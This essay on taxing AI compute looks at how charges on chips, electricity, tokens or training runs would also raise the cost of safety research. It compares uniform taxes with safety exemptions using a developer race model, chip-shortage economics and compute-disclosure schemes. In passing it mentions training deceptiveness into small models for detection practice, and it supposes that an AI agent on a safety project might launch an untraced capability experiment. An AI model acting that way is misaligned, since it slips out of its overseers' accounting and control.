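# Compute taxes that also raise the cost of AI safety research

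## Compute taxes and the safety research that would pay them

A compute tax is a government charge on the computing power, or "compute", that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), supply this compute. The usual unit is the chip-hour, or GPU-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call compute crucial for both developing and deploying AI. During development, companies train a model by passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal settings. Once the model is deployed, they run it each time a user sends a query, which is called inference.

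Developing a model also takes a great deal of research beyond the training itself, including trial runs, tests and the generation of new training data. Most of this is capability research, which aims to make AI systems more capable. A smaller part is safety research, which aims to make them less likely to cause harm. Both use the same chips, so a tax on those chips raises the cost of both, which is awkward for a government that imposes the tax because AI might be dangerous.

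### Why tax compute at all

The most common argument for a compute tax is about revenue. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so if AI systems take over paid work, the government loses revenue just when more people need its help. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that machines able to do nearly all valuable work could also erode revenue from taxes on human consumption. Others want the tax to protect jobs by making automation more expensive. The economist and Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", which Albrecht (2026) quotes and disputes in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*.

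Albrecht's main objection is that compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and that taxing inputs shrinks what the economy produces, leaving less to share. Korinek, who takes the threat to jobs seriously, also doubts that a compute tax would raise much money. The think tank ITIF, in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), estimates that at most about 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation, and would rather pay for retraining.

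These objections have less force where the tax is meant to slow dangerous development, because reducing the use of compute is then its purpose. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) explains that the companies building the most capable models collect the gains, while everybody bears the risk of losing control of such a system or of someone using it to make a bioweapon. The companies leave that risk out when they decide when to build bigger models. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality, and the textbook remedy is a tax equal to the harm. The right rate is hard to set, though. Faivre and Cen concede that the probability and size of a catastrophe are speculative, and Albrecht adds that compute may also benefit outsiders, in which case the right "tax" could even be a subsidy. A tax does have a practical advantage in the United States, because Congress can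 pass major tax bills by simple majority, while most other regulation needs enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

The alignment tax (some papers call it a safety tax) is the extra chips, time or staff needed to make an AI system safe, or the performance lost in doing so. No government collects it, unlike a compute tax. Suppose a company could build a system with 100 worth of chips if it ignored safety, but needs 110 to make the system safe. The alignment tax is 10. A government levy of 20 percent on chips would raise those figures to 120 and 132, so the alignment tax would rise to 12 but would still be a tenth of the unsafe system's cost.

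### The safety work that runs on chips

Alignment is the effort to get a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. In alignment training experiments, researchers train or retrain models, often many versions of the same one, to find out which method produces the behaviour they want. Some train a flaw such as deceptiveness into a small model to practise detecting and removing it.

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find the requests that make it misbehave, while evaluations measure what it can do and how it acts on set tasks. Both require running the model many times, often with a second model as the attacker. In interpretability research, researchers study a model's inner workings by recording the numbers that pass through it as it handles text, and they may train further models to decode the recordings.

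To monitor a model after release, the developer runs a second, usually smaller, model over users' requests and the main model's answers to catch misuse or misbehaviour, so the compute needed grows with the number of users. The AI Futures Project notes in *How to pace the US frontier* that some safety agendas need large amounts of compute in advance, for experiments, and others need it while the model is running. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), two of the group's writers, give invented figures for how a hypothetical developer might divide its compute. The classifiers that screen traffic take 4 percent, the same as all non-capability research, and capability research takes 64 percent.

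### What each kind of tax would reach

How much of this work pays depends on the tax base, the thing the government counts when it works out the bill.

Buyers pay a tax on chip purchases once, regardless of how they later use the chips. The tax applies to both safety and capability work, in proportion to the chips each uses. Developers that rent chips also pay, to the extent that the owners can pass the cost on. Ramzanali lists a tariff on AI chips, an export fee and a tax on computer equipment among the possible forms. Ordinary state sales taxes could have the same effect, but states often waive them. Virginia, for example, has kept its exemption for data-centre equipment until 2035, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026). A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would instead stop data-centre owners from deducting the full cost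 of their equipment in the first year. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, expects that change to discourage some investment without raising much money in the long run.

Electricity is easier to count because utilities already meter it, and a tax on data centres' use of it is already in force. Since 1 July 2026, Virginia has charged data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, including on qualifying power they generate themselves (Williams Mullen, *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers*, 2026). TaxProf Blog reports that the state caps the proceeds at $600 million a year and that many people describe the tax as the first of its kind in the nation. The tax expires on 1 July 2028. It exempts facilities that mainly provide internet access or communication services, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*.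 In August, Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a federal tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

An electricity tax applies equally to internal safety and capability work, and also to a good deal of computing that has nothing to do with AI. At these rates, though, it would add little to the cost of either kind of research. The tax on an advanced chip that draws about one kilowatt, cooling included, would be roughly a cent an hour. Such a chip rents for dollars an hour, so the tax would be less than 1 percent of the rental price.

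A charge per chip-hour is the most literal compute tax. Unless the law singles out particular uses, it applies to everything the chips do, from interpretability experiments to customer queries. It also requires records that electricity meters don't provide. Dean and Larsen sketch one possible form for these records, a company database that lists the chip-hours, chip type and type of work for each job. They designed it for public disclosure, not tax collection. None of the American bills described here charges by the chip-hour.

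A tax on training runs that use more than a set number of calculations would fall on the final training of new frontier models, which is capability work. It would partly exempt safety research, because most safety experiments are far smaller. But it would miss most capability research too. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay by felipecalerof, estimates that final training runs account for only about a tenth of the compute used in research and development. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 includes a size threshold, but only to help define which companies owe the tax. Thomson Reuters's *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* reports that the bill would take a one-time 50 percent stake, payable in stock, in large AI companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI. Since a company would pay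 only once, in shares, running another experiment would not raise its tax, whether the experiment was for safety or capabilities.

Tokens are the small chunks of text or other data that models read and write, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. A tax on tokens sold to users doesn't cover internal safety or capability work, because the output of those experiments isn't sold. The main bill of this kind is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced on 6 August 2026 to pay for public jobs. A company would owe either a tax based on tokens, starting at 2 percent, or a tax on revenue from AI services, starting at 3 percent, whichever is higher. Both rates rise with unemployment, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has floated a similar charge of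 3 percent on revenue from the use of models.

Accounts of the Casar bill differ on which tokens it would tax. A press release from Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), refers to the value of the tokens that companies sell. The policy tracker PRIA, in its summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, refers to tokens processed, with an exclusion for some research uses. If the law counted every token a company's models process, red-teaming and monitoring could be taxed, since both consist largely of running models over text. So could capabilities research that uses one model to write training data for the next. How much of this work was taxed would then depend largely on the scope of the research exclusion.

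A draft plan that Senator Ron Wyden's staff published in August 2026 falls between the categories. It proposes an excise tax on data centres that mainly handle AI work, and Nextgov covers it in *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). Leddy describes the tax as one on the operators' gross receipts. Under that design, a developer that rents chips for safety research would probably bear some of the cost through its rent, while one that does the research in its own data centre would have no receipts from it to tax.

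### Which taxes are meant to slow frontier AI

The American measures have other purposes. Casar and Wyden want money for workers whom AI displaces, Salinas wants it for housing, public lands and infrastructure, and Sanders wants the public to own a share of the industry. On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened a tax on American companies that build AI data centres abroad (Hill, 2026, *Trump Threatens Tax on U.S. Tech Companies Building AI Data Centers Abroad*). His threat concerns where the chips are located rather than how fast AI advances.

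Proposals for slowing frontier development come from outside government. The essay by felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on the compute a company may use for internal research and development, a tax below the cap that rises with use, and a separate cap on single training runs as a backstop. The hard cap is for harms that might arrive suddenly, such as loss of control over a system, and the tax is for harms that grow more gradually. An earlier proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Data Taxation*, would tax training data instead of compute and could put some of the proceeds into safety research.

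The essay argues that the gravest dangers come from more capable models, not from wider use of existing ones, so it rejects a flat token tax for this purpose. Faivre and Cen similarly argue that when harm starts with production and is hard to reverse, the tax should fall close to the activity that causes it. For frontier AI, that means taxing internal research compute, which safety experiments also use. A token tax on sales spares safety research because it barely affects the development that a government worried about catastrophe would want to slow.

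### A developer that spends 100 a month

A hypothetical developer spends $100 million a month on research compute, with $6 million for safety and $94 million for capability. This split follows a 6 percent figure from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The $100 million excludes the chips that serve customers and the monitoring of customer traffic. A uniform tax charges the same rate whatever the compute is for. At 20 percent, it would add $20 million to the monthly bill if the developer changed nothing, with $18.8 million falling on capability research and $1.2 million on safety research.

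The tax doesn't change the relative price of safety and capability work. A unit of compute that used to cost 1 now costs 1.2 for either use, so the developer still gives up one unit of capability work to gain one unit of safety work. But if it keeps its spending at 100, it can buy only about 83 units of compute instead of 100, and at the old proportions safety gets 5 of them instead of 6. The developer could also change those proportions, and a company racing its rivals might cut safety work first.

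Governments could deal with this in four ways. They could tax all compute alike, accepting the 1.2 charged on safety research in order to keep the rule simple. They could write a safety exemption that reduces or removes the tax on compute for safety research; removing it would lower this developer's bill to 18.8. They could collect the full 20 and earmark the revenue, meaning reserve it for safety research. Or they could replace the tax with a safety floor, a rule that some minimum share of a developer's compute must go to safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests working up to about 25 percent of all a company's compute, which is a wider base than the 100 in this example because it includes the chips that serve customers.

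## The case for taxing all compute alike

A government that taxes every chip-hour at the same rate only has to measure total compute. Tax officials don't need to know whether a job was an interpretability experiment or a trial run for the next model, and developers don't need to record what each block of compute was used for. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a paper on incentives for more efficient AI, calls a corrective tax the simplest approach and gives a tax on the number of calculations each company performs as one example. Measuring compute looks feasible. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference. Gan adds that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and that genuine safety research can also advance capability.

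An exemption would also give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research. If safety compute were exempt from a 20 percent tax, a developer that spends $100 million a month could relabel $10 million of capability work and save $2 million a month without changing any experiments. The law could prevent this by counting all research as capability work, but that would turn the exemption back into a uniform tax. Under a single rate, relabeling wouldn't reduce a company's tax. Faivre and Cen warn that a careless design invites this kind of gaming or puts the burden on the wrong companies.

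Defenders of a uniform tax can accept the $1.2 million a month charged on safety research and still argue that the tax makes the world safer, because it also discourages the other $94 million of work. If more capable systems are much harder to make safe, doing less of both safety and capabilities research could be better than doing more of both.

### A race in which compute has a price

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how developers would react if a government, or anyone else with power over the price of compute, raised or lowered it. In the model, several developers race to build a new and possibly dangerous AI system. Each buys compute at a price r per unit and splits it between capability research, which uses an amount Xₚ to improve the system's performance, and work to make the system safe, which uses an amount Xₛ.

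Performance, p, depends on compute like this:

p = B · Xₚ^β

B measures how well the developer turns compute into performance, and β (beta) measures how quickly performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the performance. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because results from neural network experiments tend to fit it.

Safety, s, has a similar formula with one extra term:

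s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster. If s is 9, the odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent (in general, s/(1 + s)). A and α (alpha) do for safety what B and β do for performance. θ (theta) measures how much harder safety gets as performance improves, so a high θ means a high alignment tax. When θ is 1, a system with twice the performance has half the odds of avoiding a disaster, unless the developer puts more compute into safety. When θ is 0, performance doesn't affect the odds. θ could even be negative for products that sell only if they are safe, such as the paper's example of self-driving cars.

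A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its own performance divided by the performance of all the developers added together. Two equal developers have a half chance each, and one with twice its rival's performance has two chances in three. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if nobody causes a disaster. In the main version of the model any developer can cause one, so the chance that none does, σ (sigma), is the product of their separate probabilities. With two developers at 90 percent each, σ is 81 percent. After a disaster nobody gets the prize, and each developer also loses an amount d. A developer's expected payoff is therefore:

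σ·q − (1 − σ)·d − r·(Xₛ + Xₚ)

Each developer's payoff depends on its expected prize, its expected loss from a disaster and its bill for compute. Each developer picks the amounts of safety and performance compute that maximize its payoff, given what its rivals do. The result is a Nash equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing its choice alone. Extra safety helps every developer, including rivals who paid nothing for it, while a developer that adds performance takes part of its reward from rivals. A race like this therefore tends to produce too little safety.

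### When a higher price makes the race safer

Putting the first formula into the second gives the odds in terms of compute alone:

s = (A/B^θ) · Xₛ^α · Xₚ^(−θβ)

Safety compute raises the odds with exponent α, and performance compute lowers them with exponent θβ. Now suppose that a tax leads a developer to cut both uses to some fraction c of their old level, so that c is 0.9 after a cut of 10 percent. The odds then change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Because c is less than 1, the odds fall if α is larger than θβ and rise if θβ is larger than α. A higher compute price therefore raises safety only if:

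θ > α/β

If safety and performance respond equally to compute, α equals β and the threshold is 1. More expensive compute then makes the race safer only if doubling a system's performance would more than halve the odds of avoiding a disaster. If the odds would fall by less than half, making compute cheaper would be safer.

Jensen and colleagues found that the condition held when they solved the model numerically for many combinations of parameters, but they didn't prove this result. They describe their claims as robust observations rather than strict mathematical results. The derivation also simplifies what developers do, because they cut both uses in exactly the same proportion only when θ is at the threshold. There, each developer keeps its total spending constant, so a 20 percent tax cuts both uses by a sixth. Away from the threshold, developers partly offset the change in the odds. If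 the odds improve, further safety work gains them less, so they move a little compute towards performance, and if the odds get worse, they move some towards safety.

### What it costs to tax safety compute

The paper's formula can also show what a uniform tax gives up compared with one that spares safety research. The example here uses invented values and isn't from the paper. It sets α and β both to 0.5. Under the uniform tax, both uses of compute fall by 10 percent, so the developer's safety compute drops from 6 to 5.4 and its capability compute from 94 to 84.6. Under the tax that spares safety research, only capability compute falls.

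| Change in the odds of no disaster | Both uses fall 10 percent | Only capability compute falls 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | −2.6 percent | +2.7 percent |
| θ = 1.5 | +2.7 percent | +8.2 percent |

The cut in safety compute multiplies the odds by 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, whatever θ is. This lowers them by about 5 percent in both rows. The gain from less capability work depends on θ. At θ = 0.5 it is 2.7 percent, too small to offset the loss, while at θ = 1.5 it is 8.2 percent, which more than offsets it.

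In the second row, a uniform tax is better than no tax but much weaker than a tax with a working exemption. It would have to cut all compute by about 27 percent to raise the odds by the same 8.2 percent. In the first row, no uniform tax helps, and a higher rate makes things worse.

The case for a single rate depends on how badly an exemption would work. Suppose developers pass off some capability work as safety research, and that this work doesn't shrink while the rest falls by 10 percent. At θ = 1.5, they would have to disguise about two-thirds of their capability compute for the exemption to do no better than the uniform tax. At θ = 0.5, the exemption never does worse, because even if all compute escaped the tax, the odds would stay the same, whereas the uniform tax would lower them.

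The 10 percent cuts are arbitrary, but the model can also be used to calculate how much a 20 percent tax would reduce compute. Suppose two identical developers each use 6 units of compute for safety and 94 for capabilities, and would lose only the prize in a disaster. With α and β at 0.5, they would choose so little safety work only if the odds of avoiding a disaster were already above 30 to 1, which means each has about a 3 percent chance of causing one. At θ = 1.5, a uniform 20 percent tax cuts safety compute from 6 to 4.9 and capability compute from 94 to 78.7, and the odds rise by 2.9 percent. With safety exempt, they rise by 9.1 percent. At θ = 0.5, the odds fall by 3 percent under the uniform tax and rise by 3.1 percent with the exemption. At either value of θ, the odds are about 6 percent lower when safety research is taxed than when it is exempt.

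All of these effects are small in absolute terms. When the odds against a developer causing a disaster are 33 to 1, raising them by 2.9 percent lowers the chance of disaster from 2.91 percent to 2.83 percent.

### How far to trust the model

Whether a uniform tax helps depends on θ, which Jensen and colleagues don't estimate. They do offer some evidence about α and β. Earlier studies had found that scores on some safety benchmarks improve with compute in roughly the same way as performance, and one of them, from 2022, found that helpful and harmless language models scale similarly with model size. That suggests α and β may be close, which would put the threshold for θ near 1. But a benchmark for harmless answers measures how current chatbots behave, while θ describes how the odds of a disaster change with systems nobody has built yet. A government therefore could not tell from the table whether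 a uniform tax would help or hurt.

The model also leaves out spillover, the capability progress that safety research produces as a by-product. Spillover should favour the uniform tax, since taxing safety research would then slow capability too, but the effect is small at these proportions. If a chip-hour of safety research advanced capability as much as a chip-hour of capability research, exempting safety compute at θ = 1.5 would raise the odds by 7.7 percent instead of 8.2, still well above the 2.7 percent from taxing everything. Safety research is only 6 percent of this developer's compute, so it can't add much to capability unless its ideas advance capability far more than that share suggests, which may well be true of a few ideas.

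The model also assumes that all developers are identical and pay the same price, but a real tax could easily miss some of them. The research group Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta own a great deal. A tax on rentals alone would therefore raise costs for OpenAI and Anthropic but spare Google and Meta, and any American tax might spare foreign rivals. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the model, Jensen warns that safety can be especially poor when one developer has only a small advantage, because those behind may sacrifice safety to catch up. Only a very large advantage reliably helps, since the leader can then stop racing and spend more on safety. A uniform tax therefore has to treat all developers alike, as well as all uses. The model also doesn't let developers enter or leave the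 race, so it can't show what would happen if the tax drove out the weaker ones.

The race also happens in a single step, so developers choose their compute once and slower research doesn't give safety work more time. Some later models include time but leave out the price. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, and the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute. The labs take 18 months. If they halved the share of compute that goes to research, they would still take only 22.1 months.

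Gan's model has no compute price, but its formula gives a rough estimate of a tax's effect. If a 20 percent tax reduced research compute by a sixth throughout, the 18 months would stretch to about 19. The square root in the formula weakens the effect of the reduction, and growth in the number of chips soon makes up for most of it. The estimate uses scenario values that Gan assumed, not measurements, but it shows how a tax that looks large in a one-step model can look small when compute is growing fast.

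*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies a market in which an AI provider sets access fees for firms that build products on its model, and both sides choose how much to invest in safety. The fee puts a price on an input, but it applies to using a finished model, so it is closer to a token tax than to a tax on the chips used in research.

Jensen doesn't recommend a uniform price rise either. The summary concludes that simply changing prices isn't an especially promising way to improve safety, and that taxes or discounts tied to what developers do, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are probably much better. An audit discount rewards the result, while a safety exemption rewards the use of the chips, but both depart from the single rate.

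### Who pays when chips are scarce

For much of 2025 and 2026, developers couldn't buy as much compute as they wanted at the going price. In October 2025, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told the memory-chip maker Micron that they would take as much as it could deliver, whatever the price, according to Reuters reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). SK Hynix, another memory maker, had sold its entire 2026 output. Chip analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote in 2026 that the largest cloud companies would spend even more if factories could make enough chips. Another SemiAnalysis report, *The Great GPU Shortage*, put the rise in rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip at 40 percent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

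During a shortage, if the number of chips is fixed for now and rents adjust until buyers want exactly that number, the chips' owners bear a compute tax. Say a unit of compute rents for 1 before a 20 percent tax. If owners passed on the whole tax and charged 1.20, some buyers would drop out and some chips would sit idle. An idle chip earns nothing, so owners would cut the rent to about 0.83, which brings the price with tax back to 1. The developer still gets 100 units for its $100 million and still uses 6 for safety and 94 for capability. The government collects about $16.7 million of that money, and the chips' owners receive that much less.

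Rents may not adjust, for example because sellers have fixed them in long contracts and share out chips among a queue of customers. Suppose a unit costs $1 but is worth $1.50 to the developer, which would buy more if it could. A 20 percent tax raises the cost to $1.20. The developer still wants every unit it can get, so it pays $120 million instead of $100 million and uses the chips as before. This time the developer bears the tax, and its profit falls by $20 million. It would use less compute only if the tax pushed the cost above $1.50 or if it ran out of cash.

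In either case, a modest tax doesn't hurt safety research or slow capability research. That removes both the main objection to a uniform tax and the main safety argument for it, leaving the tax as a way to raise money.

Chip sellers could afford to absorb a good deal of tax. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, was 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). If Nvidia cut its prices by a sixth to cancel out a 20 percent tax, its gross margin would still be about 70 percent. Over several years, lower profits could lead companies to build fewer chip factories and data centres, which would slow both safety and capability research.

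Buyers have also put up with large price rises. In November 2026, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that manufacturers had raised the price of AI servers months after signing contracts, because a memory shortage had pushed up their own costs. Financial firms building data centres paid anyway, on the grounds that "the compute is valuable". This is a reasonable parallel for a tax, since the increase came from costs and not from extra demand, although these buyers were not frontier developers. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that rents for Nvidia's B200 chip rose 48 percent from late August. This is weaker evidence, because if demand pushed rents up, the rise doesn't show how buyers would react to a tax.

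The conclusion that quantities don't change also depends on taxing every user. Epoch AI points out that frontier labs don't use most of the world's AI compute. If only those labs owed the tax, other buyers would keep rents high and could outbid them for chips. Chips could also shift between uses inside a company. Gan notes that Anthropic describes its compute in a filing as a single pool that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. A tax on research compute alone would give the company more reason to move chips from research to paying customers, even in a severe shortage. Safety research would then lose chips along with capability research, and the condition on θ would matter again.

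By late November 2026 the shortage seemed to be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. According to Parekh, SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips, cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* suggests that some developers rented too much. Parekh also cites a June JPMorgan estimate that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), updated in November, still describes demand as exceeding supply and puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, growing fourfold a year.

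If chips do become plentiful, competition will push rents closer to the cost of supplying them. Owners will then have less profit to absorb a tax and will pass more of it on, giving developers a reason to buy less. The threshold in the race model would start to affect real decisions. Even so, changes in market prices could easily outweigh the tax. A 20 percent tax on a Blackwell chip rented at $11 an hour brings the cost to $13.20, still less than small customers were paying SpaceX before the cut.

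Unlike a uniform tax, a tax that exempted safety compute would give developers a reason to move chips into safety research even while chips were scarce, though the total number of chips would stay the same. If rents had fallen to 0.83 to offset the tax, a unit of capability compute would still cost the developer 1, but a unit of safety compute would cost only 0.83.

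## The case for exempting safety compute

The textbook argument for a corrective tax is that companies should pay for the harm they cause to others. A uniform compute tax also applies to safety research, but that research makes the harm less likely when it works, so the argument doesn't justify taxing it.

An exemption makes safety compute cheaper than capability compute. If a unit of compute costs $1.00 before tax, a 20 percent tax raises the price of capability compute to $1.20 and leaves exempt safety compute at $1.00. A developer that gives up one unit of capability compute can then buy 1.2 units of safety compute, instead of one under a uniform tax.

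Suppose the developer with $100 million a month keeps to that budget, tax included, and still spends $6 million of it on safety. Compared with a uniform tax, the exemption raises its safety compute from 5 units back to 6 and leaves its capability compute at about 78. The exemption costs the government $1 million a month in revenue, all of which goes to safety compute.

A uniform tax also charges companies more if they spend more on safety. If two developers each spend $94 million on capability compute, but one spends $6 million on safety and the other $20 million, a uniform 20 percent tax charges the first $20 million and the second $22.8 million. With safety compute exempt, both owe $18.8 million. The exemption also shrinks the alignment tax. For the system that costs 100 to build unsafely and 110 to build safely, the costs after tax are 120 and 130 if the extra 10 is exempt, so a company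 that skips the safety work saves about 8 percent of the unsafe system's cost instead of 10.

How far an exemption would shift developers towards safety research depends on how readily they substitute it for capability research. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. With a 20 percent tax and safety research exempt, safety's share of this developer's compute would stay at 6 percent at an elasticity of zero, but rise to 7.1 percent at 1 and 8.4 percent at 2. Raising that share to 25 percent would take a tax on capability compute of about 420 percent at an elasticity of 1, or 130 percent at an elasticity of 2. So at a 20 percent tax, an exemption would mostly protect the safety research that companies already do.

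The Institute for Progress, a think tank, favours incentives for companies to move resources out of automated AI research, but only if that research crosses a threshold of serious risk. The resources could go into research that makes further automation safer, or into wider use of AI. A tax on research compute with a safety exemption would encourage both, because compute used to serve customers would also be untaxed.

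### Four ways to draw the line

The law has to define which compute is exempt. It could exempt certain users, training runs below a certain size, jobs that a company records as safety research, or projects that an agency has approved in advance. The table shows how each option would affect the developer if it kept using 100 units. It assumes that final training runs use 10 of the 94 capability units, in line with felipecalerof's estimate of about a tenth, and that only those runs exceed the size limit. It also assumes that the company's records are accurate and that the agency approves 4 of the 6 safety units in time.

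| Exemption by | Safety units exempt (of 6) | Capability units exempt (of 94) | Monthly tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0 | 0 | $20.0 million |
| Size of training run | 6 | 84 | $2.0 million |
| Logged workload | 6 | 0 | $18.8 million |
| Approved project | 4 | 0 | $19.2 million |

Exempting universities, non-profits and public institutes is the easiest rule to run, because users only have to prove their legal status and nobody has to examine their experiments. The exemption would cover academic safety research, but also academic work that makes models more capable. Developers' own safety teams would still pay the full tax, even though they can study unreleased models that outsiders may never see. A company could lower its bill by giving chip-hours to an outside group, much as the AI Futures Project would let companies meet a safety floor partly by donating compute to safety non-profits.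 That would help the non-profits, but not research that depends on the company's unreleased models.

The exemption also has to reach whoever owes the tax. Ramzanali lists data-centre operators, importers and exporters as the payers of chip taxes, and an importer can't know whether a university will rent a chip next year. The university could claim a refund for the hours it rents, or it could give its cloud provider a certificate that lets the provider deduct the tax on those hours from its bill.

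Exempting training runs below a set size avoids having to judge who is doing the work or what it is for. The EU's AI Act already uses a size threshold, though not for tax. It presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that developers can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before they start. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without learning trade secrets, and smaller companies stay below the threshold.

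That line is high. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so a run of 10^25 operations would take 1,000 of them about a year. In the example, 84 units of capability work would fall below the line and go untaxed.

Small training runs can add a lot of capability. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o further to reason through problems. The extra training likely took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's main training run. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the score rose from 48 to 77 percent, although part of the gain came from letting o1 think longer before answering. Companies also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's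 capabilities with only 3 percent of its training compute.

Heim and Koessler would not count such later training. When they wrote, it usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run, and developers repeat it many times for the same model. Leaving it out makes sense for their purpose of identifying models that deserve a closer look, but companies will do more of whatever a tax leaves out. A threshold would also wrongly tax the rare large safety experiment, such as training a full-size model on data without any dangerous material to see whether it is safer.

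In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest a broader count. It would include all computation that directly contributes to updating a released model's parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts, with only specific exclusions based on clear criteria. Under a tax, the developer would have to show that an exclusion applied. Many capability experiments would still go untaxed, because a discarded trial run never updates a released model. Safety training that goes into a released model would be taxable unless an exclusion covered it.

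An exemption based on logged workloads could spare a company's safety research while taxing its capability research, whatever the size of the job. The company would keep the records and propose a label for each job, and an auditor would check them. A wrong label could exempt capability work or tax safety work. Even honest companies and auditors would have trouble labeling research that serves both purposes.

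With approval in advance, a company applies before running an experiment, describing the work, how much compute it needs and why it counts as safety research. An agency or a panel of outside scientists then exempts a fixed number of chip-hours, and tax officials only have to check that the hours went to the approved project. This suits large, planned experiments like the full-size training run on filtered data, where the tax saving would justify the paperwork. It works badly for urgent research, because scientists who notice strange behaviour in a new model may want to run thousands of tests that night, before any panel could meet. An approved project also stays exempt if it unexpectedly produces a capability advance.

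The agency could reduce that last problem by requiring companies to publish what they find. The AI Futures Project recommends this for its safety floor, because a company that publishes a capability advance has paid for the compute and shared the benefit with its competitors. The project would allow approved exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's architecture.

A government could combine these rules. It could exempt universities and non-profits by status, leave out companies that use little compute, and ask only the largest developers for workload records or project proposals. That would limit the paperwork to a handful of companies that can afford it. In another of its proposals, a limit on which models may help with AI research, the AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated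 or too easy to game.

### How separate accounts would work

Exempting compute by logged workload requires records that assign each block of a company's compute to a use. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a system for producing these records, called verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the system is meant to let companies prove that they are slowing down. Larsen and Dean describe the steps, and a tax authority could use much the same process.

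The company first logs every job in a database. Each entry records the chip-hours, chip type, type of work, time, and person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs must also record the code and data used and link to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. Without those links, an agent working on a safety project could launch a capability experiment that nobody traced back to the project. For jobs that run a finished model, the log includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was later used in training. For monitoring jobs, it must include a link to the work they monitor.

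Next, the company converts its chip-hours to a common unit, such as an hour on Nvidia's H100. If a newer chip does three times as much work as an H100, each of its hours counts as three. Without this conversion, a company taxed at a flat rate per chip-hour could lower its tax by running taxed capability work on its fastest chips and exempt safety work on its oldest. The ratio can vary by type of job, so Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the ratios they use.

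The company then uses AI to classify the jobs as capability or non-capability work, and people check the results. Larsen and Dean count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also helps safety. The exempt account is therefore narrower than many safety researchers might expect.

The company also has to estimate how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips kept in case others fail, chips down for repairs and new racks it hasn't started using. A tax on chips owned would cover idle chips, but a tax on chip-hours used would not. If idle chips are exempt, auditors need to check that they are idle.

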